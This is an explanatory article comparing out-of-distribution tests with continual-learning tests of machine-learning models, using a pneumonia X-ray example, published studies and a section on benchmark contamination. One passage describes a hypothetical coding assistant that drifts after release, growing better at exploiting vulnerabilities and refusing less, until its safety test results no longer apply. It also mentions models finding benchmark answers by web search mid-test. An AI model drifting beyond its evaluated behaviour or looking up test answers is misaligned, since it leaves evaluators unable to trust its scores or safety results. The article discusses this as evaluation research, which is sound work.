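# Out-of-distribution generalisation and continual learning as tests of what a model has learned

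## What the two tests are and why they are used

Researchers test machine-learning models for out-of-distribution generalisation and continual learning when they want to know whether a model has learned something general. A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It generalises out of distribution if it performs well on data unlike the data it learned from. It learns continually if it improves with new experience and keeps the abilities it already had.

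"General" here means that a rule or skill works beyond the cases from which the model learned it. Suppose a pupil practises addition on a worksheet where no column adds up to more than nine, with sums such as 23 + 45 and 31 + 52. If she gets full marks, she may have memorised the answers. She may instead have added each column separately and written the results side by side, a shortcut that always works on this worksheet but gives 612 for 27 + 45. Or she may have learned to add, including how to carry. New sums of the same easy kind will show whether she memorised the answers, but only a sum that needs carrying will reveal the shortcut. A separate question is whether she can learn subtraction over the next month and still be able to add at the end of it.

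Psychologists find the same ambiguity in adults. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1998 experiment in which Shanks and Darby taught participants which "foods" led to an allergic reaction. The foods followed a rule of opposites, in which a pair had the reverse effect of the same foods on their own. Shanks and Darby then asked about pairs of foods that participants had seen only individually. Some participants went by resemblance and predicted that two foods that each caused a reaction would also cause one together. Others applied the rule and predicted that the pair would be safe. A quiz on the original items might not have separated these groups, because participants could pass it by remembering each item.

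### Weights, training and release

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The *training distribution* is the full mix of data and tasks used in training, including how often each kind of item occurs. The weights usually stay fixed after the developer releases the model, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them.

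A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, goes through several rounds of training before release. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every round (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of general text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3.
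- Mid-training continues the exercise on a smaller and more specialised mix, which for Olmo 3 meant 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions.
- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example requests paired with good responses and trains it to produce responses like them.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and adjusts the weights so that answers that earn a reward, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem, become more likely.

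Developers vary the stages of training. The Olmo team, for example, added a stage on long documents after mid-training and, before reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learned from contrasting pairs of responses. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and they use it for any phase between pretraining and the final training on a target data set. The training distribution of a finished language model covers all of these stages, so a test can look nothing like the pretraining text and still closely resemble something from fine-tuning.

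### Scoring a finished model on different data

Call the training distribution P and the trained model f. The standard check in machine learning is to hold back some data from P during training and score f on it afterwards. Such data is *in-distribution*: it comes from the same source as the training data, with the same frequencies, although the individual items are new. The quantity of interest is the expected loss,

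R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where x is an input, y the right answer, ℓ the loss on that one item, and E the average over everything that P might produce. Ordinary generalisation means that this number is low on new items and not only on the items from training.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses the same procedure with different data. The tester takes a model f trained on P, keeps it fixed, and measures R(f; Q) on a different distribution Q. A difference between P and Q is a *distribution shift*, and *OOD generalisation* is good performance despite it. Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" in looser senses. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Testing it on new United Nations documents is an in-distribution test. Testing it on requests from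 ordinary users is an OOD test, because their sentences are more colloquial and differ in length and word frequency. The shift need not look large to a person. For example, Taylor and colleagues mention a model trained on medical images from one hospital and tested on images from another.

A thought experiment that Arjovsky takes from earlier work shows what an out-of-distribution test can reveal. Someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it classified the photographs mainly by whether the landscape was green or beige. Held-out photographs from the same collection would mostly have shown the same pairing of animal and landscape, so an in-distribution score would have given little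 warning of the failure.

Arjovsky also gives a numerical version. In it, x1 is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity to predict, y, is x1 plus random noise of variance 1, and x2 is β times y plus more noise of variance 1. So x1 helps to cause y, while x2 is a by-product of y, and β can differ from one setting to another. If β is 10 throughout the training data, a model that predicts y by dividing x2 by 10 has an expected squared error of 0.01. A model that predicts x1 has an expected squared error of 1, a hundred times worse, so anyone choosing between the two on held-back training data would reject it. When β is −200, one of Arjovsky's test cases, the error of the model that relies on x2 rises to about 882, while the error of the model that relies on x1 is still 1.

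The ranking reverses because x2 was the better predictor only under P. Collecting more data from P would not have helped, since the shortcut really is more accurate there.

No model can pass every test of this kind. If Q is unrelated to P, nothing learned from P will help. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that a model can hardly cope with even all reasonable shifts at once. Arjovsky therefore defines the goal relative to a family of possible test distributions, and scores a model by its highest expected loss on any distribution in that family. The choice of family is an assumption about which changes matter, and the claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" means little without a specified shift.

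### Scoring a system that goes on learning

An OOD test requires f to stay fixed, while a continual-learning test examines how the system changes. The system receives data sets D1, D2, …, DT in order and may change after each one, and the tester scores it on both new and old material. *Continual learning* means improving over such a sequence while keeping earlier abilities. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lays out the classical formulation, in which each data set is a task with its own distribution and its own loss. After task k, the ideal system has a low total expected loss over tasks 1 to k, even though its access to the earlier data is limited.

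The limit on access to old data matters because a developer who could keep everything might retrain from scratch on all of it each time, and the model would not need to retain anything through an update. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strong version of this limit, with no access to old data, from a relaxed one with partial access, such as a small buffer of saved examples. Some newer work limits computation instead of stored data, which is closer to the situation of a company that has kept its old data but cannot afford to train on all of it again.

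The main obstacle in continual learning has been *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces the observation to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and gives the usual explanation. A neural network stores different tasks in overlapping weights. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce the new loss, which doesn't measure performance on the old task. People forget too, but Shi and colleagues contrast this loss with the way people add skills while keeping most of what they had.

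*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a model forgets in proportion to how far an update moves it. Forgetting also depends on the training that came before the update. Liu and colleagues measured how well small language models still predicted ordinary web text after fine-tuning on something narrower. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, a model with a billion weights had a loss on web text of 3.134 if all its earlier training had used web text, and 3.018 if mid-training had mixed in some mathematics.

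A fall in the score also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Hou and colleagues report that Zheng and others found part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the model had stopped applying what it had learned to the task.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), for example, allows the system to change in any way between stages. It may alter its weights, edit its standing instructions, write to an external memory or do nothing. After every stage, the researchers score it on the test sets of all the stages, including those it has not reached, and they also score the original model for comparison. In one experiment, they took Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, through three unrelated tasks: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. Each task had 500 training examples.

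One method, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. Its finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain by the end of the biology stage. So a model can forget even when its weights don't change, if the new instructions leave out what the old ones supplied. Another method, SDFT, trains the weights but pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour. It was the only method in the comparison to finish with all three scores at or above their starting values.

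Language models can also improve at a task by using information in their current input, with no change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, a prompt may contain a few product reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, followed by one without a label, which the model will often label correctly. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes effects within a prompt that resemble those of continual learning, including knowledge transfer and interference. The improvement is lost once the prompt is gone, unless another part of the system has saved the text, and researchers disagree about whether in-context learning counts as continual learning.

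### Why researchers treat the results as evidence

The OOD test works by ruling out other explanations for a good score. Memorised answers don't help with items that did not appear in training in any form, and a shortcut fails when the coincidence it relies on no longer holds. If the tester picks a test distribution Q in which the real rule still holds but the likely shortcuts do not, the best remaining explanation for a good score is that the model has learned the rule.

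Research on people gives this some support. Taylor and colleagues describe work by Casale and others in which participants learned to sort lines, pressing one button for short steep lines and another for long shallow ones, and then saw lines beyond the range they had practised on. Participants carried the sorting over to the new lines when the task suited a rule people could put into words, but not when it depended on gradually acquired habit. Other researchers found the same failure in macaques and pigeons.

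However, a tester can rule out only the shortcuts they have thought of. Taylor and colleagues warn against equating successful generalisation with any particular mechanism, since a person may also generalise by combining separate memories on the spot.

Arjovsky links OOD generalisation to general intelligence through the example of people, who handle unfamiliar settings and a wide range of tasks by drawing on experience of other ones. Hou and colleagues argue that a generally intelligent system would also need continual learning, because it would have to work in a world where conditions keep changing and new tasks keep arising, and no training data assembled beforehand can cover that. The continual-learning test is therefore meant to measure a general ability to learn, beyond what the system has already learned.

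The clearest example uses material that did not exist when the model was trained. Another experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, all later than the model's pretraining data, and identified which facts had changed and which had stayed the same. A system that learns well should revise the changed facts and keep the others. The original model cannot have stored the new answers, so a correct one must come from the update or a lucky guess. Memorising a new fact does not show a general skill, though. To show that, the test questions must go beyond the new training items.

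The same argument supports requiring a system to keep its old abilities. A system that forgets the previous task whenever it learns a new one never has more than one narrow skill at a time, however quickly it learns.

Leading researchers disagree about which of these abilities current models lack. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, lists continual learning among the gaps in current models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suspects that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, according to Transformer.

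## How to tell which of the two a test measures

A claim that an X-ray classifier scores 90% at a new hospital could come from either kind of test. The developer may have run the finished classifier on the hospital's images, or may have trained it on several thousand of them first. Three questions about the procedure usually settle which it was:

1. May the system change after it meets the new data?
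2. Does it get examples or feedback from the new distribution before the tester scores it?
3. Does the tester score its old abilities again?

| What the test measures | May the system change? | Examples or feedback first? | Old abilities scored again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD generalisation | No | No | No need |
| Domain adaptation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continual learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An OOD test need not rescore old abilities because an unchanged system will do as well on them as before, apart from any randomness in its answers.

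*Domain adaptation* means fitting a trained model to a new distribution. In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) note that it doesn't require the model to remember the old one. They give the example of robots that learn in a simulator and then transfer to the real world, after which it hardly matters if they get worse at the simulator. Lesort et al. consider continual learning harder because the model must also keep its old abilities.

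Some tests are hard to classify. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* examines VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about pictures, in which the common answers differ between the training and test data. Most published methods relied on knowing how the benchmark's makers had built that difference. If "no" was the common answer in training, for example, a method could answer mostly "yes" in the test. Researchers also used the test set to choose between models. Even if the models never trained on the test items, their developers had used information about the new distribution to design and choose them, so the scores no longer cleanly measured OOD generalisation. In-context learning is also hard to classify, because the weights stay fixed while the prompt supplies examples.

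### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia from hospital A's X-rays. It scores 92% on new images from hospital A and, without further training, 70% on images from hospital B. After the developer trains it on images from B, it scores 90% on new images from B and 75% on images from A.

The 92% at hospital A is an ordinary in-distribution score and serves as the baseline. The 70% at hospital B is the OOD result, 22 points lower. The 90% shows that the classifier can learn to work at B, but it isn't an OOD score, because the training distribution by then includes images from B. A developer who stopped there would have run a domain-adaptation test. The 75% measures how much the classifier has kept of what it learned at A. The continual-learning result is the rise at B from 70% to 90% together with the fall at A from 92% to 75%.

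Averaging the two hospitals' results can hide the fall. With equal weighting, the classifier's average rose from 81% to 82.5% after the update, so a developer who published only the average could present the update as a small improvement.

To repeat the OOD test on the updated classifier, the tester needs a third hospital. Suppose the classifier scored 80% at hospital C before it trained on B and 71% afterwards. It would have become worse at handling an unfamiliar hospital, although it never trained on C's images. This is OOD forgetting, and the tester could not detect it from the scores at A and B.

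A tester should also check that the two hospitals label the same images in the same way before attributing a fall in score to the classifier. Lesort and colleagues use *virtual drift* for a change in the inputs that doesn't alter the right answer for each one, and *real concept drift* for a change in the right answers. Different X-ray machines would produce virtual drift. If doctors at A called a faint shadow pneumonia and doctors at B called it healthy, that would be real concept drift. Because the same image would then have two right answers, no unchanged classifier could score full marks at both hospitals. Some of the fall at A after training on B would also be unavoidable, unless the classifier was given the hospital each image came from.

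### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a system passes each test if its score stays within five points of the original 92%. To pass the continual-learning test, it must score that well on the new material and still do so on the old.

The classifier in the example fails both. It probably relied on something specific to hospital A, such as the look of images from one machine, and then overwrote what it had learned.

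A system that passes only the continual-learning test might save a few hundred images from every hospital and mix them into each later round of training. It scores 70% on its first day at hospital B, then 90% after training there, and still scores 91% at hospital A. But at hospital C it starts at 70% again. It learns and retains what is specific to each hospital without learning what the hospitals have in common.

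A classifier might detect pneumonia from the lungs alone and score 90% at both B and C without any change. If its developer then trains it to find broken ribs, using no pneumonia images, and its pneumonia score falls to 60%, it passes only the OOD test. The same is true of a model that generalises well but cannot learn anything new.

To pass both tests, a classifier would have to score about 90% at the new hospitals without further training, then learn to find broken ribs and still recognise pneumonia. The continual learning test needs a new task like finding broken ribs because a classifier with a good OOD result at hospital B has little left to learn from B's pneumonia images, which can make them useless for that test.

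### When a difference in distribution is too little to go on

All of this assumes that hospital B's images are out of distribution. Under a common definition, any data set is out of distribution if its distribution differs from that of the training data. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that this definition is ambiguous, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made it only in limited cases.

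For a pneumonia classifier trained on Hospital A's January images, the July images are out-of-distribution (OOD) because the patients differ a little. Photographs of cats are also OOD. The classifier might handle the July patients perfectly and label every cat as pneumonia, and both results would be called OOD performance.

Farquhar and Gal separate four types of OOD data. The X-ray examples below are illustrations of the types, not their own.

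- Transformed distributions: hospital A's own images after someone has blurred them or lowered the contrast.
- Related distributions: images from hospital B, which come from other patients and machines but pose the same question.
- Complement distributions: whatever lies outside the training data, such as an X-ray of a knee. The classifier can't give a correct diagnosis of pneumonia here, so the tester would want it to flag the image as unsuitable.
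- Synthetic distributions: artificial chest images from a computer program.

The right behaviour differs across the list. On a blurred image or one from hospital B, the classifier should give the diagnosis it would have given before, while on the knee image it should give none. Farquhar and Gal also offer a template for researchers to state which shifts their work covers. For the classifier above, researchers could claim only that it failed to generalise to one related distribution, since they don't know how it would perform on blurred images.

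### Three kinds of continual-learning test

Continual-learning results need a similar label. Van de Ven and Tolias proposed three scenarios in 2019, which differ in what changes from one stage to the next and in what information the system receives during testing.

In *task-incremental* learning, the tester tells the system which task each item belongs to. Suppose a classifier learns to separate aeroplanes from ships and then dogs from cats. A picture of a dog comes labelled as part of the dog-and-cat task, so the classifier only has to choose between those two. In *class-incremental* learning, the picture has no task label, and the classifier must choose among all four. In *domain-incremental* learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a street camera that keeps improving at detecting bicycles. The hospital example belongs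 here too, since the answer is always pneumonia or no pneumonia.

The choice of scenario can change a score more than the choice of method does. *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023) tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. The method DER++ scored 58.9% when it was given the task and 16.3% when it had to choose among all 100 classes. Experience replay, another method, scored 57.8% and 11.8%. Random guessing would score 10% in the first scenario and 1% in the second. Changing the scenario lowered each method's score by more than 40 points, while the two methods differed by less than 5 points in either scenario.

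A system that is given the task label can avoid forgetting entirely. If the X-ray system were given the hospital each image came from, it could use the original classifier for A and a retrained copy for B, and score 92% on A and 90% on B. That might be a sensible product, but it would be weak evidence that one model can learn something new without losing something old.

The time of scoring also matters. Lesort and colleagues distinguish a system's final performance from its cumulative performance. For the first, the tester waits until the end of the sequence and scores the final model on every stage. For the second, the tester adds up the losses along the way:

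Σ ℓ(f_(t−1)(x), y), with (x, y) from stage t,

where f_(t−1) is the model as it stood before it learned from stage t. They recommend final performance for models that developers will freeze before release, and cumulative performance for systems that go on learning in use.

The cumulative sum scores each model only on the data that comes next, so right after a change of distribution it works like a brief OOD test. It penalises forgetting only if an earlier kind of data returns. Otherwise, a system could score well despite having forgotten everything it learned in the first month.

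### Attempts at a single theory

Several researchers have tried to describe both subjects with one set of definitions. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) drops the usual assumption that training and evaluation data come from the same distribution. Other learning settings, including transfer, continual and lifelong learning, then become special cases. The paper's "OOD learning" is much broader than OOD generalisation because it includes systems that train on the new distribution.

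Their main tool is *learning efficiency*, which compares a learner with itself. For a given task, it is the learner's expected error after training on data S, divided by its expected error after training on data S′:

LE(S, S′) = error(S) / error(S′).

Suppose S is hospital A's images and S′ is those images followed by hospital B's. On B's patients, the error falls from 30% to 10%, so the efficiency is 3, and any value above 1 means the added data helped. On A's patients, the error rises from 8% to 25%, so the efficiency is 0.32. Geisa and colleagues define a value below 1 as forgetting. Strictly, the errors should be averages over many possible training sets, but the hospital has only one. The same formula covers both learning and forgetting, and it separates what the system could already do from what it gained from the added data.

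They also prove that a problem can allow weak learning without allowing strong learning when training and evaluation data come from different distributions. A learner learns *weakly* if more data reliably makes it somewhat better, and *strongly* if enough data brings it as close as anyone likes to the best possible result. When the data come from the same distribution, any problem that allows weak learning also allows strong learning. Out of distribution, images from hospital B might improve a classifier's results at hospital A only up to a point, however many are added.

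A 2024 revision of *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* still describes many of these kinds of learning as lacking formal definitions, and offers its own in the hope that they will lead to universally agreed ones.

*Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) considered a system that faces two tasks in alternation, with the labels reversed in one of them, so no fixed rule can do well on both. In its simulation, the task changed every 500 steps. Online gradient descent, a standard method, adapted each time, but its error rose sharply at every switch. Follow-the-leader, another standard method, picks the model with the best average record so far. It learned one task and failed at the other. Neither method used the regular timing of the switches. The paper left to future work whether its definition of prospective learning covers continual and OOD learning.

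De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, developed the idea into a fuller theory. In the standard theory a learner chooses one predictor. Here it takes the data up to time t and chooses a whole sequence of predictors, one for each future moment. Its risk is the expected long-run average of its future losses, given what it has seen:

R_t(h) = E[ lim (1/τ) Σ ℓ(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s) | data up to t ],

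where the sum runs over the τ moments after t, h_s is the predictor for moment s, and τ grows without limit.

One of their examples is a coin that shows heads with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. Anyone who makes the same guess every day will be wrong half the time, but guessing tails on odd days and heads on even days lowers the error rate to 20%, the lowest possible. A learner can discover the alternation from past tosses, and then needs no new data when the day changes.

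Other changes are predictable only for a short while. In another example, the outcome repeats the previous day's value with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches. The next day is easy to predict, but predictions of the distant future are no better than a coin toss, so the best long-run error is 50%. If the loss puts more weight on the near future, with each day counting 90% as much as the day before, the best possible error drops to 35.7%.

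De Silva and colleagues place both out-of-distribution generalisation and continual learning inside this framework. If the data come from only two distributions, the problem reduces to the classical one of a shift between training and test data. Continual learning with unannounced task changes is close to their own setting, but it is meant to keep error low on past data, whereas their learner is meant to keep it low on future data. They report that existing continual-learning algorithms failed on their test problems, built from artificial data, handwritten digits and small photographs, while their own method, which takes time as an additional input, succeeded. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the method's risk approaches the best possible value.

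The theory connects the two subjects, but it doesn't make the two tests interchangeable. Prospective risk counts only future losses. If hospital A closed for good, a learner could forget everything about A's patients without increasing its prospective risk, but it would fail a continual-learning test. The theory is also most useful when changes follow a pattern, and a learner could not predict from hospital A's past that the learner's developer was about to sell it to hospital B. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) continues work on the framework.

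### Forgetting without any shift

In a continual-learning test, the distribution normally changes from stage to stage, and the system has only one portion of the data at a time. Lee and Storkey separated these two difficulties to test whether continual learning is only a matter of coping with new distributions. If it is, a system should have no trouble when the distribution stays the same.

Lee and Storkey trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 in three ways. The offline version had all the data at once. The chunked version trained on ten portions of the data, one after another, each with the same balance of the 100 classes. The full continual-learning version also trained on ten portions in turn, but each held ten classes that did not appear in the others. The chunked and full versions used DER++ and could store up to 2,000 old images. Lee and Storkey repeated the comparison on Tiny ImageNet,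 a larger set of photographs, with storage for up to 5,120 images.

| Data set | Offline | Chunked, no shift | Full continual learning | Share of the loss due to chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.72% | 63.35% | 53.00% | 50.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.63% | 50.54% | 39.02% | 46.69% |

On CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy fell by 20.72 points between the offline and the full version. It fell by 10.37 points in the chunked version, where the distribution never changed, so about half of the loss occurred without any distribution shift. Smaller portions lowered accuracy further, to around 45% with 1,000 images per portion. On the chunked data, the specialised continual-learning methods did no better than plain training, except when the portions were so small that the images these methods save made a difference.

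The exact share depends on the experiment's design. This figure comes from one method, ten portions, and an abrupt shift in which every class is new. Lee and Storkey point out that real changes are often smoother, which could make chunking even more important.

They attribute the loss to forgetting. When they trained on 50 portions, the classifier reached 100% accuracy on each portion immediately after training on it, so it had learned the images. Its accuracy on those images then quickly fell to about the same level as on images it had never seen. This is a narrower kind of forgetting than the one at hospital A. The classifier lost its advantage on particular training images, but its accuracy on new images from the same distribution kept rising, so the hospital test, which uses new images each time, would have shown an improvement.

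Lee and Storkey found a remedy that worked with and without a shift. They saved the weights at the end of each portion and tested the average of all the saved weights. Without a shift, this added 8.22 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.73 on Tiny ImageNet for the smallest portions. In full continual learning, it improved the four methods they tried by 6.4 to 12.0 points on average, though it made a few individual results worse.

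These findings contradict Lesort and colleagues' assumption that forgetting comes from changes in the data distribution or in the learning goal. A poor continual-learning score may therefore mean that the system copes badly with new kinds of data, or only that it needs to see its data more than once. A tester can find out which by running the same system on the same data in shuffled portions.

### Both families of methods on the same data

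The two research communities have each developed training methods, and *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared them directly. The benchmark has six tasks, built on five data sets in which every item is dated. In one task, a model classifies students in American high-school yearbook photographs as male or female. It trains on portraits from 1930 to about 1970 and is then tested on later ones, in which hairstyles and clothes are different.

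In the main evaluation, a model trains on everything up to a cut-off date and is then frozen and scored on the later periods. In the other, the model trains on one period after another and is scored after each update on the next few periods.

The continual-learning methods trained models on the periods in order, with or without some protection for old knowledge. The invariance methods, which come from OOD research, look for patterns that hold across different stretches of time. Yao and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, on all the earlier data together. The results below come from the test with a cut-off date. They are percentages of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where they are a ranking score on which guessing would get 50. Each range runs from the worst method in a family to the best.

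| Task | Ordinary training, same period | Ordinary training, later period | Four continual-learning methods, later period | Five invariance methods, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 78.7–82.0 | 76.7–83.7 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.0–44.3 | 43.9–53.7 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2–66.4 | 56.1–58.8 |
| Deaths in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 61.8–63.4 | 73.7–78.0 |
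| Topics of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.4–70.5 | 69.5–71.2 |
| Subjects of research preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.2–50.4 | 35.8–47.8 |

Models given ordinary training did worse on the later data in all six tasks. The abstract gives an average fall of 20%, but the first two columns of figures differ by an average of only 11.5 points. Yao and colleagues also trained models on data from both periods to check whether the later items were simply harder, and concluded that the shift caused the fall. The 90% after retraining at hospital B supports the same conclusion about the X-rays.

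Neither family of methods was better overall. The continual-learning methods beat every invariance method at predicting hospital readmissions and sorting preprints, but scored at least ten points below all of them at predicting deaths. Yao and colleagues write that the continual-learning methods did worse than the invariance methods on every task except the yearbook task, but their own figures don't support this. Their broader conclusion, that no method was consistently more robust than ordinary training, is sounder.

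By the three questions at the start of this section, the test with a cut-off date is an OOD test, even for the continual-learning methods, because training ended before the models received any later data. Preventing forgetting therefore improved a method's score only if the old knowledge helped with later periods. The test with repeated updates looks more like continual learning, but its main measures cover only the periods ahead, so a model could forget the 1930s entirely without scoring lower.

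Forgetting may even have helped with preprints and hospital readmissions. Yao and colleagues attribute the good results there to the tendency of step-by-step training to favour the most recent periods. When the world changes gradually, recent data are a better guide to the next year than much older data. So favouring recent periods can improve a method's OOD results but would lower its score on retention.

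The models in both studies were small by current standards, and none was a chatbot, so the scores are out of date, but the designs are still useful. Lee and Storkey published their study in conference proceedings in 2025 with the same main finding. The 2026 experiments with Qwen3-8B used a language model instead and scored every task after every stage, which separates three measurements. Scores on the stage just finished measure new learning, scores on earlier stages measure retention, and scores on later stages measure what the system can do before it gets any examples from them. Scores on later stages are OOD scores only if nothing in the model's original training resembled those tasks.

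## Why the training data of a deployed model is hard to know

A tester who wants to know whether hospital B's X-rays are new to the pneumonia classifier can ask its developer for a list of the training images. Nobody outside the company has such a list for a commercial chatbot, and even the company may be unable to tell from it whether a particular test question is new. A high OOD score could therefore come from a general skill or from training on examples very close to the test. A gain in a continual-learning test is just as hard to interpret if the training data already included the "new" task.

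### Secrecy and size

Developers of commercial models usually describe their training mix in a few general sentences about web pages, licensed material and user data. Some also explain how they dealt with *contamination*, the presence of test material, or its equivalent, in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of nine models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method the developers named matches strings of text. A typical filter deletes training text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test item. Google mentions a check on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't describe it. Documentation for newer releases tends to omit the subject or refer readers to older documents.

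Even if a developer published all of a model's training data, there would be too much for anyone to read. Olmo 3's pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens, and Spiesberger and colleagues cite 30 trillion for some versions of Meta's Llama 4. Researchers have to search this text with programs, which find only the kinds of resemblance they were designed to detect.

### New material at every stage

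The stages after pretraining add material much closer to a typical test. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set has about two million prompts with responses, and its reinforcement-learning set has 169,000 prompts. To improve a model's mathematics, developers collect problems, often from the same competitions and textbooks that benchmark authors use.

Developers use other models to write some of this material, having them rephrase web pages, invent exercises and write out solutions. Rephrasing web pages at scale produces reworded copies of any test items they contain, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more of these copies than Olmo's. If a stronger model writes the solutions, it may also draw on test items from its own training data, which the new model's developer may never have been able to inspect.

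Reinforcement learning adds practice environments, such as a simulated office or a code repository with an automatic checker. Developers buy some of these from outside firms. A supplier might model an environment on a well-known benchmark because customers want to improve on it, and the buyer might not know.

### Changes after release

Developers replace released models with updated versions, and outsiders learn little about how often they do this, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A developer may collect user feedback, fine-tune a new version on it, evaluate that version and replace the old one with it.

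A test result therefore applies to only one version of a model. Suppose a chatbot solves 40% of a set of new puzzles in March and 60% in May. The developer may have improved its reasoning, or the puzzles may have entered the training data in between, perhaps from a published paper, or from the tester's own conversations if the developer trains on user data. An unannounced update halfway through a continual-learning test would be worse, because the tester would mistake the effects of the update for learning or forgetting by the system.

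The Oxford commentary is mainly about a further step, in which a model's weights change continuously as people use it. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. People who object to its refusals usually turn out to have good reasons, so it refuses less. By the end, the original test results no longer describe the model. The commentary said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for leading models. Its suggested remedies include logging what a model has learned since release and automatically re-evaluating it when it drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested.

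A model with web search can also find the answers during the test, on a page that reproduces the benchmark, even if no such page was in its training data. Han and colleagues called this "search-time data contamination" in 2025. Training records don't show this, so the tester has to check which pages the model opened.

### The prompt, the tools and the scoring rule

An X-ray classifier takes an image as input, whereas a language model's input includes the instructions, any examples, the descriptions of its tools and the results they return. The *harness*, the software around the model during a test, supplies all of this, so it helps to determine x in the notation used earlier. The scoring rule specifies which outputs count as right, so it helps to determine y and the loss ℓ.

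A familiar puzzle can be out of distribution if it comes with tools the model has never used. A new problem can also be closer to the training data than it looks, because the developer may have trained the model for months to solve problems in the same coding tool and submit answers in the same format.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that a popular open-source scoring harness marked only about 70% of the reference solutions correct on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. That error is larger than most differences between models. The researchers helped the harness's developers fix it and warned that some scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

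Scores also depended on the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few or no copies of the test. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word could stop them from reproducing a memorised solution.

### Why the developer may not know either

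A developer with the whole training set can check whether it contains a test item's exact words, but that doesn't settle whether the model learned the answer from something else. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that ordinary language is repetitive. A text that was never in the training data may overlap heavily with it, while a lightly reworded training text no longer matches its original.

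Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Their example is a function that flattens a nested list, which appears in a Python benchmark and, with different code and comments, in Olmo's training data. This can happen without anyone leaking the test item, because many programmers write the same function independently.

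Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's open training data for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MuSR (in this study, long murder mysteries). Olmo 3's developers had already put the data through a standard filter. The search covered a 1% random sample of the pretraining and mid-training text and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

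The first step was to turn every text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar content get similar lists. This took two days on eight high-end chips. They then compared each test item with every training text by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two embeddings. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

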